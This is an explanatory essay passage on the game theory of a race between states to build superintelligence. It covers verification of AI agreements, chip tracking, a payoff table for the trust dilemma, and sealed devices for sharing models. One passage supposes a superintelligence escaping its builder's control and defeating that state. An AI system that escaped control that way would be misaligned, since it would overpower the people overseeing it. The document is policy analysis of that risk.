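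Aarne and Petrie calculate that states could keep such an agreement if winning the race is worth up to 1.5 times as much to them as the present balance, the first to cheat has at most a 75% chance of winning, and the race carries at least about a 10% risk of catastrophe. A simplified version of the calculation gives nearly the same result. If the balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe 0, then cheating is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 when there is no risk of catastrophe. A risk of about 11% lowers that to 1, the same as keeping the balance. But if victory is worth 2 and the first to cheat has a 90% chance of winning, the risk has to be at least about 44% to remove the advantage of cheating.

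According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the tools that treaties need most, including meters and off-switches built into chips, are still in research and development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording the data going into and out of a group of AI chips as evidence of how their owner used them. Rivals would not have to agree on a processor they both trust.

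Tracking chips' locations is closer to being used. In November 2026, the US Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to verify where advanced chips are. The industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Tracking could expose smuggling, but it wouldn't show what anyone was training on the chips.

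### Why racing may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that two assumptions count against racing to superintelligence: that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. Some people start from the same assumptions and conclude that states will race whatever anyone proposes.

If both are true, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the project succeeds, since it could not defend itself afterwards. A system able to defeat the world's strongest armies could also defeat the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies, so a democracy that won the race could still lose its democratic government.

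Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to. The table shows the payoffs they use for one of the two states.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

Unlike in the ticket game, both states holding back is an equilibrium. Both racing is also an equilibrium, so each state's choice depends on how much it trusts the other. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better if q is above 1/9, or about 11%. Inspections could therefore miss a lot and still give each state enough confidence to hold back.

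The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If it were 9, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival wouldn't race before it held back itself. If it were 11, the state would race whatever its rival did, as in the ticket game. Leaders who are sure they can control superintelligence may see the payoffs this way, even if they are wrong.

Katzke and Futerman show how even a cautious state could race to build superintelligence. In their example, the United States believes that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it instead, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it does better to build. If an agreement with inspections cut that 20% to 5%, it would do better to hold back.

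States may find it hard to verify such an agreement. Katzke and Futerman think controls on AI in general would probably fail because its military and civilian uses are so hard to separate. But they expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need enormous data centres. However, the companies closest to building superintelligence also sell AI to the public and run it in enormous data centres, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were being used for. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that better algorithms may eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

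States can take some useful steps without an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. States could likewise share methods for aligning superintelligence, because no state benefits if a rival loses control of it.

### When one aim works against another

Better ways to make promises help rivals conspire as well as keep the peace. If three rivals can bind themselves not to attack, two of them can also bind themselves to attack the third. Reputation has the same drawback. It lets ticket agents punish agents that flood the site, but it also lets sellers punish other sellers for cutting prices. Requiring every rival's approval for new rules on AI chips would stop two of them from using those rules for a private pact. However, any one rival could then block an urgent safety rule, and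 two could still make a private pact by other means.

Spreading powerful AI more widely shortens the leader's lead and gives an attacker more rivals to beat, but it also puts dangerous capabilities in more hands. Suppose each holder of a powerful model has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, through misuse or by accident. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then about 5% with five holders and 63% with 100.

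Secure chips might ease this conflict. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leader could let other states run its model privately on sealed devices that stop them from copying it or removing its safeguards. The other states would benefit from the model but would still depend on the leader for a better one.

The devices would also have to be very secure. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one in every thousand. That would give a 63% chance of catching someone who slipped in 1,000 altered devices, but only a 1% chance of catching someone who slipped in ten. A single altered device might be enough to steal the model.
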